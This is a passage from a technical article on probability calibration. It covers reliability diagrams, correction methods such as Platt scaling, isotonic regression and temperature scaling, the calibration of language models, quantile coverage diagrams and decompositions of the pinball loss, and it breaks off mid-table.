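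Random forests can produce a weaker sigmoid for a different reason. If an event is practically impossible, the average over 500 trees is 0 only if every tree predicts 0. Trees can only err upwards here, so any error raises the average. Near 1, errors lower it in the same way. The shape of the curve therefore shows the direction of the error, but identifying the cause also requires knowing how the classifier works.

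### Why naive Bayes gives the opposite curve

Naive Bayes assumes that the features of a case are independent within each class. Suppose that rainy and dry days are equally common, and that a falling barometer is three times as common before rain as before dry weather. The probability of rain after a falling barometer is then 0.75. Four barometers in the same room would all show the same thing, so it would still rain on only 75% of the days when they fell. But naive Bayes multiplies the odds by three for each barometer, which gives odds of 81 to 1 and a probability of 0.988.

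If a rising barometer is equally strong evidence for dry weather, four rising barometers bring the stated probability of rain down to 0.012, although it rains on 25% of those days. The left end of the curve is then above the diagonal and the right end below it, as with the overconfident rain forecaster who said only 10%, 50% or 90%. Real features rarely duplicate each other completely, but most overlap, and each overlap pushes the score further towards 0 or 1.

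### The curve as a correction

If events with a score of 0.7 happen 83% of the time, the obvious fix is to replace 0.7 with 0.83. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tested two ways of doing this for every score at once.

Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed for support vector machines in 1999, passes the score f through a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B)).

With A = −8 and B = 4, for example, a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5, but 0.7 becomes 0.83 and 0.3 becomes 0.17. The method chooses A and B to make the observed outcomes as probable as possible. To guard against overfitting, it replaces the outcome labels 1 and 0 with targets slightly inside that range. With 30 positive and 970 negative cases, the targets are 31/32 for the positives and 1/972 for the negatives.

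Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error by pooling neighbouring cases that are out of order. Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan had already used it on several classifiers. In their earlier paper, *Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers*, simple binning had been enough to improve naive Bayes significantly.

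Both corrections need to be fitted to cases that the classifier has not trained on. A powerful classifier may rank every negative training case below every positive one, and a correction fitted to those cases would turn every score into 0 or 1.

Platt scaling suits boosted trees, boosted stumps and support vector machines because a logistic curve has the same shape as their error. It also helps naive Bayes, but the logistic curve doesn't match the shape of that error, and isotonic regression does better when there is enough data. In *Beta calibration*, Kull, Filho and Flach (2017) later proposed a family of curves that also includes the diagonal and the inverted sigmoid. These curves outperformed the logistic curve for naive Bayes and AdaBoost.

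Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana varied the calibration set from 32 to 8,192 cases to find out how much data the corrections need. Platt scaling did better on small sets, up to somewhere between 200 and 1,000 cases depending on the classifier, because isotonic regression fits a more flexible step function that follows the noise. With 1,000 cases or more, isotonic regression did at least as well. In the companion paper, the changeover for boosted trees comes at about 2,000 cases, so these figures are only a rough guide. For classifiers that were already well calibrated, such as neural networks, a correction fitted to a small set made the probabilities worse.

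The companion paper reports the results for boosting as cross-entropies. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so lower is better.

| | Uncorrected | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, mean of eight problems | 0.484 | 0.380 | 0.381 |
| Boosted stumps, mean of eight problems | 0.607 | 0.464 | 0.466 |
| Boosted trees, letters A–M against N–Z | 0.390 | 0.145 | 0.141 |
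| Boosted trees, particle physics | 0.827 | 0.789 | 0.779 |

The gain was large for the letters and small for the particle physics problem, where the two classes overlap heavily and no relabelling of scores can separate them. Platt scaling can reduce the reliability term in Murphy's decomposition, but it leaves resolution unchanged because it keeps the cases in the same order. For the same reason, naive Bayes and single decision trees remained among the weaker methods after correction.

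Of the ten classifiers, random forests, bagged trees and neural networks gave the best probabilities before correction. After correction, boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines did. Boosted trees were already good at telling the cases apart, but their scores had been on the wrong scale.

The 2005 paper concerns the probabilities of events and contains no quantile forecasts, so its sigmoid curves are not coverage diagrams. Its legacy for quantiles is the practice of diagnosing miscalibration from the shape of a curve and then using that curve to correct it. Recalibrating quantile levels follows the same two steps.

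### Neural networks after 2005

The finding that neural networks are well calibrated did not hold for later networks. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 categories. The smaller network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

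With 100 categories, the diagram needs a new definition of the event. Guo and colleagues took the probability of the network's most probable label as its confidence and plotted it against how often that label was correct. This diagram does not show whether the probabilities of the other 99 labels are accurate.

They summarised each diagram by its expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n/N) |accuracy − mean confidence|,

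where the sum runs over the bins and n of the N cases fall in each bin. This is the weighted average distance from the diagonal that Adams and Adams had used in 1961, under a new name.

Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling, a version of Platt scaling with a single parameter, to correct the networks. A network computes a raw score for each label, then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by the same number T before the conversion. If two labels have scores of 3 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.88, which falls to 0.73 with T = 2. The label with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

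| Network and data | ECE before | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, CIFAR-100 | 4.9% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 110 layers, CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| 161 layers, ImageNet photographs | 6.3% | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| Text classifier, 20 newsgroups | 8.0% | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Text classifier, Reuters news | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.2% |

A single number could remove most of the error, which suggests that the large networks were overconfident in much the same way everywhere. There was little error to correct on the Reuters articles.

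Guo and colleagues linked the overconfidence to deeper and wider networks and to changes in training practice, though they did not claim to have proved the cause. Training minimises the cross-entropy, and they suggested that once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the cross-entropy further only by becoming more confident. It still makes mistakes on new images, so its confidence on them is too high. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on those images rose.

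Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had seen the same problem with trees. When they boosted full decision trees to minimise cross-entropy directly, the trees soon separated the training cases perfectly and the probabilities moved towards 0 and 1. The average cross-entropy on test cases was 0.499, worse than the 0.484 from ordinary boosting without any correction. Their neural networks did not have this problem, probably because they were small by later standards and because the diagrams showed the best-calibrated of many versions.

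Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues point to evidence that some newer network architectures are underconfident, or overconfident in one part of the diagram and underconfident in another. In their own experiments, changing the quantity that training minimises was enough to produce either pattern.

### Language models

People commonly get a confidence from a language model either by asking it for a probability or by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree.

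Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured a model's confidence by drawing 50 answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. If 40 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence in Paris is 0.8. They ran over 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, using models with between half a billion and about 70 billion parameters.

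When base models, trained only to predict text, answered directly, their curves were close to the diagonal, whatever the model's size. Models trained further as assistants were mostly overconfident, with curves below the diagonal. When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, their curves were above it, because their most common answer was almost always right even when only a modest share of the samples agreed on it.

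Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the good calibration of base models to when training stops. Developers of language models watch the cross-entropy on unseen text and stop before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers often keep training to improve accuracy. This explanation fits Guo and colleagues' account, and a comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter models also supports it. The base model and a version trained on example answers, both of which had minimised cross-entropy, were better calibrated than a version trained on preferences between answers.

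Stated probabilities vary much more from model to model. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them give a probability with each answer. The ECE ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. One human volunteer scored 0.053. Flash-Lite's curve was nearly flat, so its stated confidence had little to do with whether it was right.

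Calibration also depends on the type of question. In *BAS* (2026), large models had an ECE near zero on multiple-choice medical questions, but on open-ended factual questions the ECE of the models tested ranged from 49% to 84%. A good diagram for one type of question is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another.

Forecasts can also have a low ECE while carrying little information, like those of the forecaster who says 50% every day. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) therefore report the Brier score alongside the ECE in *CALIBER*. They trained models to state one confidence before reasoning and another after each answer. The reward for the second was based on squared error, in effect the Brier score, and the reward for the first was similar. For a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, the ECE was 52.5% lower than with the best single-confidence method. The Brier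 score also improved, so the gain did not come merely from repeating an average.

The most extreme recent diagram is in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026). Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. After removing unsuitable problems, they had 87 left.

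| Stated probability | Conjectures | Mean stated | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 |

Solving nine open conjectures is a considerable achievement, but the model's stated probabilities implied that it would solve about 54. Every point is far below the diagonal, and the ECE is 0.513. Some of the problems were related, so the results are not fully independent, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. The model's choice of problems doesn't explain it either, because a calibrated forecaster would be right about half the time on problems it rated at 50%, whichever problems it chose.

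Murphy's decomposition, calculated from the table, gives a reliability of about 0.267, a resolution of 0.010 and an uncertainty of 0.093. Miscalibration therefore accounts for nearly all of the amount by which the Brier score of 0.351 exceeds the unavoidable uncertainty. The probabilities were still somewhat informative, because the model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a probability of 0.75 or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. Platt scaling could lower the probabilities without changing their order, although nine successes are very few for fitting a curve.

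## Observed coverage at every quantile level

The coverage diagram compares the nominal level of each predicted quantile with its observed coverage, for many levels at once. To draw it:

1. Choose a set of levels, such as 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9.
2. At each level τ, work out the coverage, the share of outcomes at or below their predicted τ-quantile.
3. Plot this share on the vertical axis against τ on the horizontal axis, and add the diagonal.

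The quantile diagram needs no bins, unlike the binary one, so with 200 forecasts and nine levels, all 200 outcomes contribute to each of the nine points. Because the points share the same outcomes, neighbouring points are correlated. A temperature below the predicted 0.1-quantile is also below the 0.2-quantile and every higher one, so nine points on the same side of the diagonal are much weaker evidence than nine independent results.

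### The same curve from the PIT

For continuous, strictly increasing distributions, coverage at level τ is the share of PIT values up to τ, so the coverage diagram is the empirical distribution function of the PIT. For five forecasts with PIT values of 0.08, 0.35, 0.42, 0.66 and 0.91, the curve starts at 0 and rises by 0.2 at each of these values. Coverage is 0.2 at level 0.1 and 0.6 at level 0.5. If the forecaster gives full distributions, the analyst can draw the whole curve without choosing levels.

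A PIT histogram sorts the same values into bins of equal width. Each bar shows how much coverage rises across its bin. If coverage is 0.26 at level 0.1 and 0.34 at level 0.2, the first two bars contain 26% and 8% of the cases, when each should contain 10%. A flat histogram corresponds to a curve on the diagonal.

The histogram is more common than the curve, but its appearance depends on the choice of bins. Gneiting and Resin call the curve a PIT reliability diagram and describe it as a rarely used alternative that avoids this problem. They drew it for the Bank of England's quarterly inflation forecasts since 2004. One quarter ahead, parts of the curve were outside the range that chance would explain, but the deviations were minor. Calibration was much worse at horizons of a year or more.

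### Quantile calibration error

To reduce the diagram to one number, average the vertical gaps between the points and the diagonal. For m levels, the quantile calibration error is

QCE = (1/m) Σ |coverage at τ − τ|.

If coverage is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the QCE is (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/3 = 0.067. *Parity Calibration* (Chung, Rumack and Gupta, 2023) uses 100 equally spaced levels between 0 and 1. The QCE weights all levels equally, whereas the ECE for classifiers gives more weight to bins with more cases.

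The terminology is inconsistent. Chung and colleagues use "quantile calibration" for correct average coverage at every level and list "probabilistic calibration", "average calibration" and plain "calibration" as other names for it. Gneiting and Resin use "quantile calibrated" for the stricter, conditional property. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses the abbreviation QCE for a measure that takes the predicted values into account, so its numbers are not comparable with those of Chung and colleagues.

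### Bias, overconfidence and underconfidence

Suppose the outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a forecaster always issues a normal distribution with mean b and standard deviation s. The predicted τ-quantile is b + sz, where z is the τ-quantile of the standard normal distribution (−1.28 at level 0.1, 0 at level 0.5 and 1.28 at level 0.9). The expected coverage is then

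coverage at τ = Φ(b + sz),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If b = 0 and s = 1, coverage equals τ at every level. The last column of the table gives the QCE averaged over all levels between 0 and 1.

| Forecast | Coverage at 0.1 | Coverage at 0.5 | Coverage at 0.9 | QCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Biased high (mean 0.5, standard deviation 1) | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
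| Overconfident (mean 0, standard deviation 0.5) | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Underconfident (mean 0, standard deviation 2) | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.995 | 0.10 |

The biased forecaster's quantiles are all too high, so too many outcomes fall below them and the whole curve is above the diagonal. A forecaster with a bias of −0.5 would have a curve below the diagonal. In the PIT histogram, an upward bias makes the bars shrink from left to right, here from 22% of cases in the first of ten bars to 4% in the last.

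The overconfident forecaster's low quantiles are too high and its high quantiles are too low, so the curve starts above the diagonal, crosses it at the median and ends below it. The PIT histogram is U-shaped, with 26% of cases in each of the outer bars. An underconfident forecaster makes the opposite errors, so hardly any outcomes fall outside its outer quantiles. Its curve is a steep S, and its histogram has a hump in the middle. The QCE is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the direction of the gaps between the curve and the diagonal.

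Real forecasts often combine these errors. A forecast with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has coverage of 0.44 at level 0.1, 0.69 at the median and 0.87 at level 0.9. Both errors raise coverage at low levels, but they nearly cancel at high levels, so the curve stays above the diagonal until level 0.84. Checking the median first helps, because a wrong spread alone would leave its coverage at 0.5 in this example.

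Overconfidence gives the same shape here as in a binary diagram, but bias is easy to misread. A coverage curve above the diagonal means that the predicted quantiles were too high, whereas a binary curve above the diagonal means that the predicted probabilities were too low, because the event happened more often than forecast.

### Why central intervals are not enough

Another way to check the forecasts is to plot only the coverage of central intervals against their nominal probability. For normal outcomes, this gives the following results.

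| Forecast | 50% interval | 80% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased high (mean 0.5, standard deviation 1) | 45% | 75% | 86% |
| Overconfident (mean 0, standard deviation 0.5) | 26% | 48% | 59% |
| Biased high and wider (mean 0.5, standard deviation 1.12) | 50% | 80% | 90% |

The first two forecasters' intervals all cover too few outcomes, so both sets look too narrow. The overconfident forecaster's intervals are too narrow, but the biased forecaster already has the correct spread and only needs to lower the mean.

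Someone who saw only the interval coverage might widen the biased forecaster's distributions until that coverage was correct. This gives the forecast in the last row, whose interval coverage looks sound at all three probabilities. Yet 17% of outcomes fall below its 80% interval and only 3% above, and 69% fall below its median. A shop that stocks enough to meet the 0.9-quantile of demand expects to run out one time in ten. With this forecast it would run out about one time in forty and be left with unsold goods. A coverage diagram would reveal the bias because it shows coverage at each quantile level separately.

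### Relabelling the levels

If 80 of 100 outcomes fall at or below a forecaster's 0.95-quantiles, the obvious repair is to call these values 0.80-quantiles. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, made this into a general method, modelled on Platt scaling for classifiers:

1. Take a set of cases with known outcomes, preferably ones the model has not trained on, and compute the PIT of each outcome.
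2. For each PIT value p, work out the share of PIT values that are p or less. These pairs are the points of the coverage curve.
3. Fit a non-decreasing function R to the points. Kuleshov and colleagues recommend isotonic regression.
4. For each new case, replace the predicted distribution function F(y) with R(F(y)).

The points of a coverage curve never go down, so the isotonic regression in step 3 fits a function that passes through them.

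For the overconfident forecaster with a standard deviation of 0.5, R maps the old level 0.9 to 0.74. The new 0.9-quantile is the old quantile with a coverage of 0.9, which is the one at level 0.995. Its value is 0.5 × 2.56 = 1.28, the true 0.9-quantile of the outcomes. If this forecaster had issued only the quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9, relabelling could not have produced a new 0.9-quantile, because the highest issued quantile has a coverage of only 0.74.

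The correction doubles the width of this forecaster's 80% interval, from 1.28 to 2.56. The forecasts become less sharp but better overall, and the continuous ranked probability score improves from 0.61 to 0.56. Relabelling also fully corrects the biased and the underconfident forecasts, because each forecaster makes the same error in every case. It would barely help Hamill's three students, whose different errors nearly cancelled in the team's average coverage.

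Kuleshov and colleagues tested the method on eight public datasets of 194 to 8,192 cases, holding out a quarter of each for testing. Their calibration error is the sum of the squared gaps between the chosen levels and the observed coverage.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, mean of eight datasets | 0.125 | 0.030 |
| Neural network, "auto" dataset | 0.205 | 0.017 |
| Neural network, "cpu" dataset | 0.163 | 0.065 |
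| Bayesian linear regression, mean of eight datasets | 0.077 | 0.036 |
| Bayesian linear regression, "mpg" dataset | 0.053 | 0.057 |
| Bayesian linear regression, "bank" dataset | 0.073 | 0.083 |

The neural network improved on all eight datasets. After recalibration, its error on each dataset was also lower than that of concrete dropout or deep ensembles, whose errors averaged 0.15 and 0.13. Linear regression got slightly worse on two datasets where its error had not been large. In a separate test on estimating depth from photographs, the error fell from 0.055 to 0.024.

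Kuleshov and colleagues advise fitting the correction to separate data, but in their experiments they fitted it to the training data and reported no significant overfitting. The gains are real for these models, since the test cases were new, but reusing the training data is risky. A model that fits its training data very closely looks underconfident on that data because the outcomes lie so near its predicted medians. A correction learned from that data would narrow the model's intervals, which may already be too narrow for new cases.

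They also forecast daily sales of a grocery item in four stores. The original network's 90% intervals missed most of the sales figures, while the recalibrated ones contained about 90% of them. In a simulation, a program used the forecasts to order stock with a shelf life of five days. Its average profit per store was $61,690 with the recalibrated network, $60,894 with a deep ensemble and $60,082 with concrete dropout. The advantage is only 1% to 3%, and without a result for the original network, it is unclear how much came from recalibration.

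The method even works for a model that gives only a single best guess. Counting how many outcomes lie at each distance from the guess gives intervals with the right average coverage. But the intervals have the same width in every case, so they don't show which cases are harder to predict.

Relabelling can increase the size of the errors even when there is enough data and conditions are stable. Kuleshov and colleagues say that it can make the median or another quantile worse only if there is too little data or conditions change, which is true of average coverage. Imagine two equally common kinds of case, for both of which the forecaster gives a median of 0. In the first kind, the forecast standard deviation is 1 and the outcomes have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. In the second, the forecast standard deviation is 10 and the forecast is correct. Coverage at the median averages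 0.67, and relabelling brings it to 0.5 by moving the medians to −0.5 and −5. The average absolute error falls for the first kind but rises by more for the second, so overall it rises from 4.57 to 4.93. Pinball loss is therefore worth checking as well as coverage after any recalibration.

### Passing without information

A more basic objection is that the uninformative long-run forecaster also passes the coverage test. Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge this and require forecasts to be sharp as well, measuring sharpness by the average variance of the predicted distributions. Their method also starts from a trained model, so it keeps what that model has learned about differences between cases.

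Chung and colleagues describe a forecast that has a perfect coverage diagram but leaves out a predictable pattern. The outcome is always negative on odd days and positive on even days. Taken together, the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, and the forecaster issues that distribution every day, so coverage is right at all levels. But a hospital that wants to know whether tomorrow's number will be lower than today's gets poor advice. The forecast implies a 54% chance of a fall after an outcome of 0.1, when a fall is certain, and a 46% chance after −0.1, when a fall is impossible.

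This forecaster's flaw would be visible in the order of the PIT values, which alternate between the lower and upper halves of the range, but the coverage diagram doesn't show that order. Gneiting and Resin therefore also plot the autocorrelation of the PIT, which measures how strongly each value is related to earlier ones, in their analysis of the Bank of England's forecasts. Autocorrelation wouldn't reveal a long-run forecaster if the days were independent, because the forecaster's PIT values would then be independent too.

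Another response is to require a stricter kind of calibration. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2021) proposes a training procedure that aims at distribution calibration, which Gneiting and Resin call auto-calibration. Chung and colleagues consider it unattainable in practice. Even if a model attained it, the objection would remain, because the constant long-run forecast is also auto-calibrated. The 2021 paper answers the objection more convincingly by reporting the pinball loss, which it calls the "check score", alongside the calibration error, because the pinball loss exposes an uninformative forecast.

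### Coverage in recent time-series models

Time-series foundation models train on large collections of data, such as sales, traffic and electricity use, and can forecast series outside that data. Many of them issue quantiles directly. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared five such models with two baselines. The foundation models were consistently better calibrated and tended not to be systematically overconfident or underconfident.

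The results for newer models are somewhat less favourable. *Pythia* (2026) reports the coverage of its models' uncorrected quantiles. The 80% intervals of the Tiny model covered 74.6% of outcomes, and those of the Small model covered between 70.6% and 72.2%, depending on how far ahead it forecast. The Tiny model's coverage is almost exactly that of the forecaster with a bias of 0.5. An unbiased forecaster whose standard deviation was 11% too small would also have this coverage, so interval coverage alone isn't enough to identify what went wrong. In 1.8% of the Tiny model's forecasts, at least one quantile was above the quantile at the next higher level. Such forecasts are not valid distributions and have no PIT, although their coverage at each level can still be counted.

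*$t_0$* (2026) reports coverage by quantile level as well as by interval for a model tested on 97 forecasting tasks. With all outcomes pooled, coverage was within 0.014 of the nominal value at all eleven levels, and was 0.500 at the median. Averaged over datasets, the 80% and 50% intervals covered 77.7% and 48.2% of outcomes. Pooling gives large datasets more weight than averaging over datasets does, so the model was probably better calibrated on the large ones.

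Coverage by level helps to explain the shortfall. Averaged over datasets, coverage was between 0.004 and 0.025 below nominal at every level from 0.2 upwards. If the model had only been overconfident, coverage at levels such as 0.2 and 0.3 would have been too high. Coverage that is too low on both sides of the median suggests that the predicted quantiles are slightly too low, so widening the intervals alone would be the wrong correction.

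*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* extends the check to levels as extreme as 0.01 and 0.99. For the better-calibrated models, Moirai-Base and Chronos-2, the coverage errors became smaller towards the extremes, but this is only partly reassuring because there is less room for error there. In the example with a bias of 0.5, coverage at level 0.01 is 0.034. The gap is only 0.024, but outcomes fall below the quantile more than three times as often as they should, and that ratio matters more than the gap to someone who has to prepare for rare events.

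The same study found that pooling forecasts for different horizons hides errors. A forecaster's intervals can be too wide for tomorrow and too narrow for next month, and the pooled diagram can still look good. In the study, the error at the worst single horizon more than doubled between short-term and long-term tasks.

### Counts and other outcomes with ties

The basic recipe fails when outcomes often equal the predicted quantile exactly, as happens with small counts. Suppose that each week a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to no deaths, 0.3 to one death and 0.1 to two. Over 100 weeks, there are no deaths in 60, one in 30 and two in 10, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated. Yet the predicted 0.1-quantile is zero, and 60% of the outcomes are at or below it. The diagram therefore shows a point at 0.6 where the diagonal is at 0.1, as if the forecast had a severe high bias.

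Wolffram's pair of inequalities for counts solves this. In a sample, the share of outcomes strictly below the predicted quantile (the lower coverage) must be at most τ, and the share at or below it (the upper coverage) must be at least τ.

| Level | Predicted quantile | Lower coverage | Upper coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |

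Wolffram's coverage plot has a vertical bar from lower to upper coverage at each level instead of a point. Apart from sampling error, a calibrated forecaster's bars all touch the diagonal. If 75 of the 100 weeks had had no deaths, the bar at level 0.7 would start at 0.75, above the diagonal, which would mean that the predicted quantile of one death was too high. The bars at levels 0.1 and 0.5 could not show this error, because they start at 0 and would only get longer.

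Wolffram applied the plot to forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths from the public US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, in which each forecast consists of 23 quantiles. Nationally, deaths were so numerous that the count rarely equalled a predicted quantile, so lower and upper coverage coincided and the plot was an ordinary coverage diagram. In Vermont, where weekly deaths were few, the two differed greatly. One of the three models, an ensemble that combined forecasts with a good recent record, was well in line with calibration when Wolffram considered both kinds of coverage, but would have looked unreliable if he had considered only one.

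The bars work properly only if the predicted quantiles are values that can occur. When a forecaster reports a 0.1-quantile of 0.3 deaths instead of zero, no outcome can equal the forecast. If 60% of weeks have no deaths, lower and upper coverage are both 0.6, and the forecast fails at level 0.1. The forecast is wrong, since the 0.1-quantile of those outcomes is zero, but rounding it down to zero would have avoided the failure.

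The randomised PIT is an alternative that gives a single curve, though the curve changes slightly with each set of random draws. It is also a stricter test for counts. Gneiting and Resin prove that a uniform PIT guarantees correct coverage in Wolffram's sense at every level, and give an example with three possible outcomes in which coverage is correct at every level but the PIT is not uniform.

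## Predicted quantiles against the quantiles that occurred

A forecaster can have exactly the right coverage at every level and still be wrong almost every day. Suppose tomorrow's temperature departs from the usual by Y = X + noise, where X is the part that anyone could know today. X and the noise are independent, and both are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The best possible forecast is then a normal distribution with mean X and variance 1. A forecaster who overreacts to X issues a normal distribution with mean 2X and variance 2.

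This forecaster's error, Y − 2X, equals the noise minus X. It is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 + 1 = 2, the variance the forecaster states. The PIT is therefore uniform, and the coverage curve lies on the diagonal. If the days are independent, the PIT values are too, so their autocorrelation shows no problem either.

To find the problem, compare each predicted quantile with the actual quantile of the outcomes on the days with that prediction. Write z for the standard normal τ-quantile. The predicted τ-quantile is

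q = 2X + √2 z, so X = q/2 − z/√2.

Given X, the outcome is normal with mean X and variance 1, so its actual τ-quantile is X + z. Substituting for X gives

actual τ-quantile = q/2 + (1 − 1/√2) z.

At level 0.9, z is 1.28 and the actual quantile is q/2 + 0.375.

| Predicted 0.9-quantile | Actual 0.9-quantile | Coverage on these days |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.625 | 46% |
| 0 | 0.375 | 82% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 90% |
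| 2 | 1.375 | 97% |
| 4 | 2.375 | 99.8% |

The forecaster's distribution is centred too far from the usual temperature and is too wide, with a standard deviation of 1.41 instead of 1. These two mistakes cancel out on average, so the coverage curve is already correct and relabelling the levels with the method of Kuleshov and colleagues would change nothing. The right correction is to halve each predicted 0.9-quantile and add 0.375.

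Gneiting and Resin prove that such cancelling cannot happen if the error, the outcome minus the predicted quantile, is independent of the prediction. In that case, correct coverage at a level implies conditional calibration at that level. The overreacting forecaster's errors and predictions have a correlation of −0.71, because high predictions tend to be too high and low ones too low.

### Building the diagram

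The conditional quantile diagram makes this comparison for a whole set of forecasts. According to Wolffram, Sabrina Bentzien and Petra Friederichs were the first to propose it, in *Decomposition and graphical portrayal of the quantile score* (2014), where they applied it to precipitation forecasts from the German weather service. Their construction uses bins:

1. Fix one level τ and take the predicted τ-quantile from every forecast.
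2. Sort the cases by this predicted value and divide them into bins with equal numbers of cases.
3. In each bin, find the τ-quantile of the outcomes.
4. Plot it against the mean predicted value in the bin, and add the diagonal.

The third step is the only real difference from the binary diagram, which uses the mean of the outcomes, since the frequency of an event is the mean of its zeros and ones. With five bins and a very large number of days, the overreacting forecaster's diagram for level 0.9 has these points:

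| Fifth of the days | Mean predicted 0.9-quantile | 0.9-quantile of the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest predictions | −0.99 | 0.00 |
| Second | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Third | 1.81 | 1.30 |
| Fourth | 2.88 | 1.83 |
| Highest predictions | 4.61 | 2.82 |

The curve is much flatter than the diagonal and crosses it near 0.75. The two outer points are slightly higher than −0.12 and 2.68, the values given by the formula q/2 + 0.375, because days with different values of X share a bin. This spreads out the outcomes in the bin and raises their 0.9-quantile. It would affect a perfect forecaster too. In the top fifth, the mean prediction would be 2.68 and the 0.9-quantile of the outcomes 2.82, so the point would lie above the diagonal although every forecast was right.

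Narrower bins reduce this distortion but contain fewer outcomes. With 20 cases in a bin, the observed 0.9-quantile depends on the two or three highest outcomes. Precipitation is also difficult to bin because the correct median is zero on many days. All cases with a predicted median of zero belong in the same bin, so the bins cannot all contain the same number of cases.

### Splitting the pinball loss

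Bentzien and Friederichs also split the average pinball loss into the same three parts as Murphy's Brier score. Write L(x, y) for the pinball loss of a predicted τ-quantile x when the outcome is y. For the bin that contains a given case, let xₖ be the mean prediction and tₖ the τ-quantile of the outcomes, and let t₀ be the τ-quantile of all outcomes together. Averaged over all cases,

- reliability = average of L(xₖ, y) − L(tₖ, y)
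- resolution = average of L(t₀, y) − L(tₖ, y)
- uncertainty = average of L(t₀, y).

The average loss of the binned forecasts is then reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. As with the Brier score, there is a small remainder if the predictions within a bin differ.

The expected loss added by a wrong quantile depends on how many outcomes lie between the predicted and actual quantiles, so these terms, unlike Murphy's, cannot be read off the diagram as squared distances. Two points at the same distance from the diagonal can add very different amounts to the expected loss. When the overreacting forecaster predicts a 0.9-quantile of 4, the prediction is 1.625 too high and adds 0.12 to the expected loss on those days. A prediction that was too low by the same amount would add 0.38, because outcomes are much more common below the actual 0.9-quantile than above it.

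### Recalibrated forecasts and constant shifts

Gneiting and Resin cover the binary diagram and the conditional quantile diagram with one theory. Their theory applies to forecasts of a property of the outcome's distribution, such as its mean, a quantile or the probability of an event. The recalibrated forecast is the actual value of that property among the cases with the same prediction. Their reliability diagram plots the recalibrated forecast against the original one. This gives the binary diagram when the property is an event probability and the conditional quantile diagram when it is a quantile.

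The theory does not cover some properties, such as the standard deviation. In the temperature example, the forecaster who knows X always predicts a standard deviation of 1, which is correct every day. But because the prediction is the same every day, the recalibrated value is the standard deviation of all the outcomes together, 1.41. A reliability diagram for standard deviations would therefore show these correct predictions as miscalibrated. Quantiles, means and event probabilities don't have this problem, because calibrated predictions of them stay calibrated when days with the same prediction are pooled.

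Gneiting and Resin split the average score as Siegert did, by comparing the original forecast, the recalibrated forecast and the best constant forecast. Neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative. For the pinball loss, miscalibration is zero only if the forecasts are conditionally calibrated, and discrimination is zero only if the recalibrated forecast is the same in every case.

They then split miscalibration into an unconditional and a conditional part. The unconditional part is the improvement in score from adding the same number to all the predicted quantiles, chosen to make average coverage correct. For the pinball loss, this is the best number to add. The conditional part is the further improvement that full recalibration would bring. With the pinball loss, both parts are always zero or positive. With other scores that reward an honest quantile, the unconditional part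 can be negative.

For the temperature example, the split can be worked out exactly at level 0.9:

| Predicted 0.9-quantile | Mean pinball loss | Unconditional miscalibration | Conditional miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
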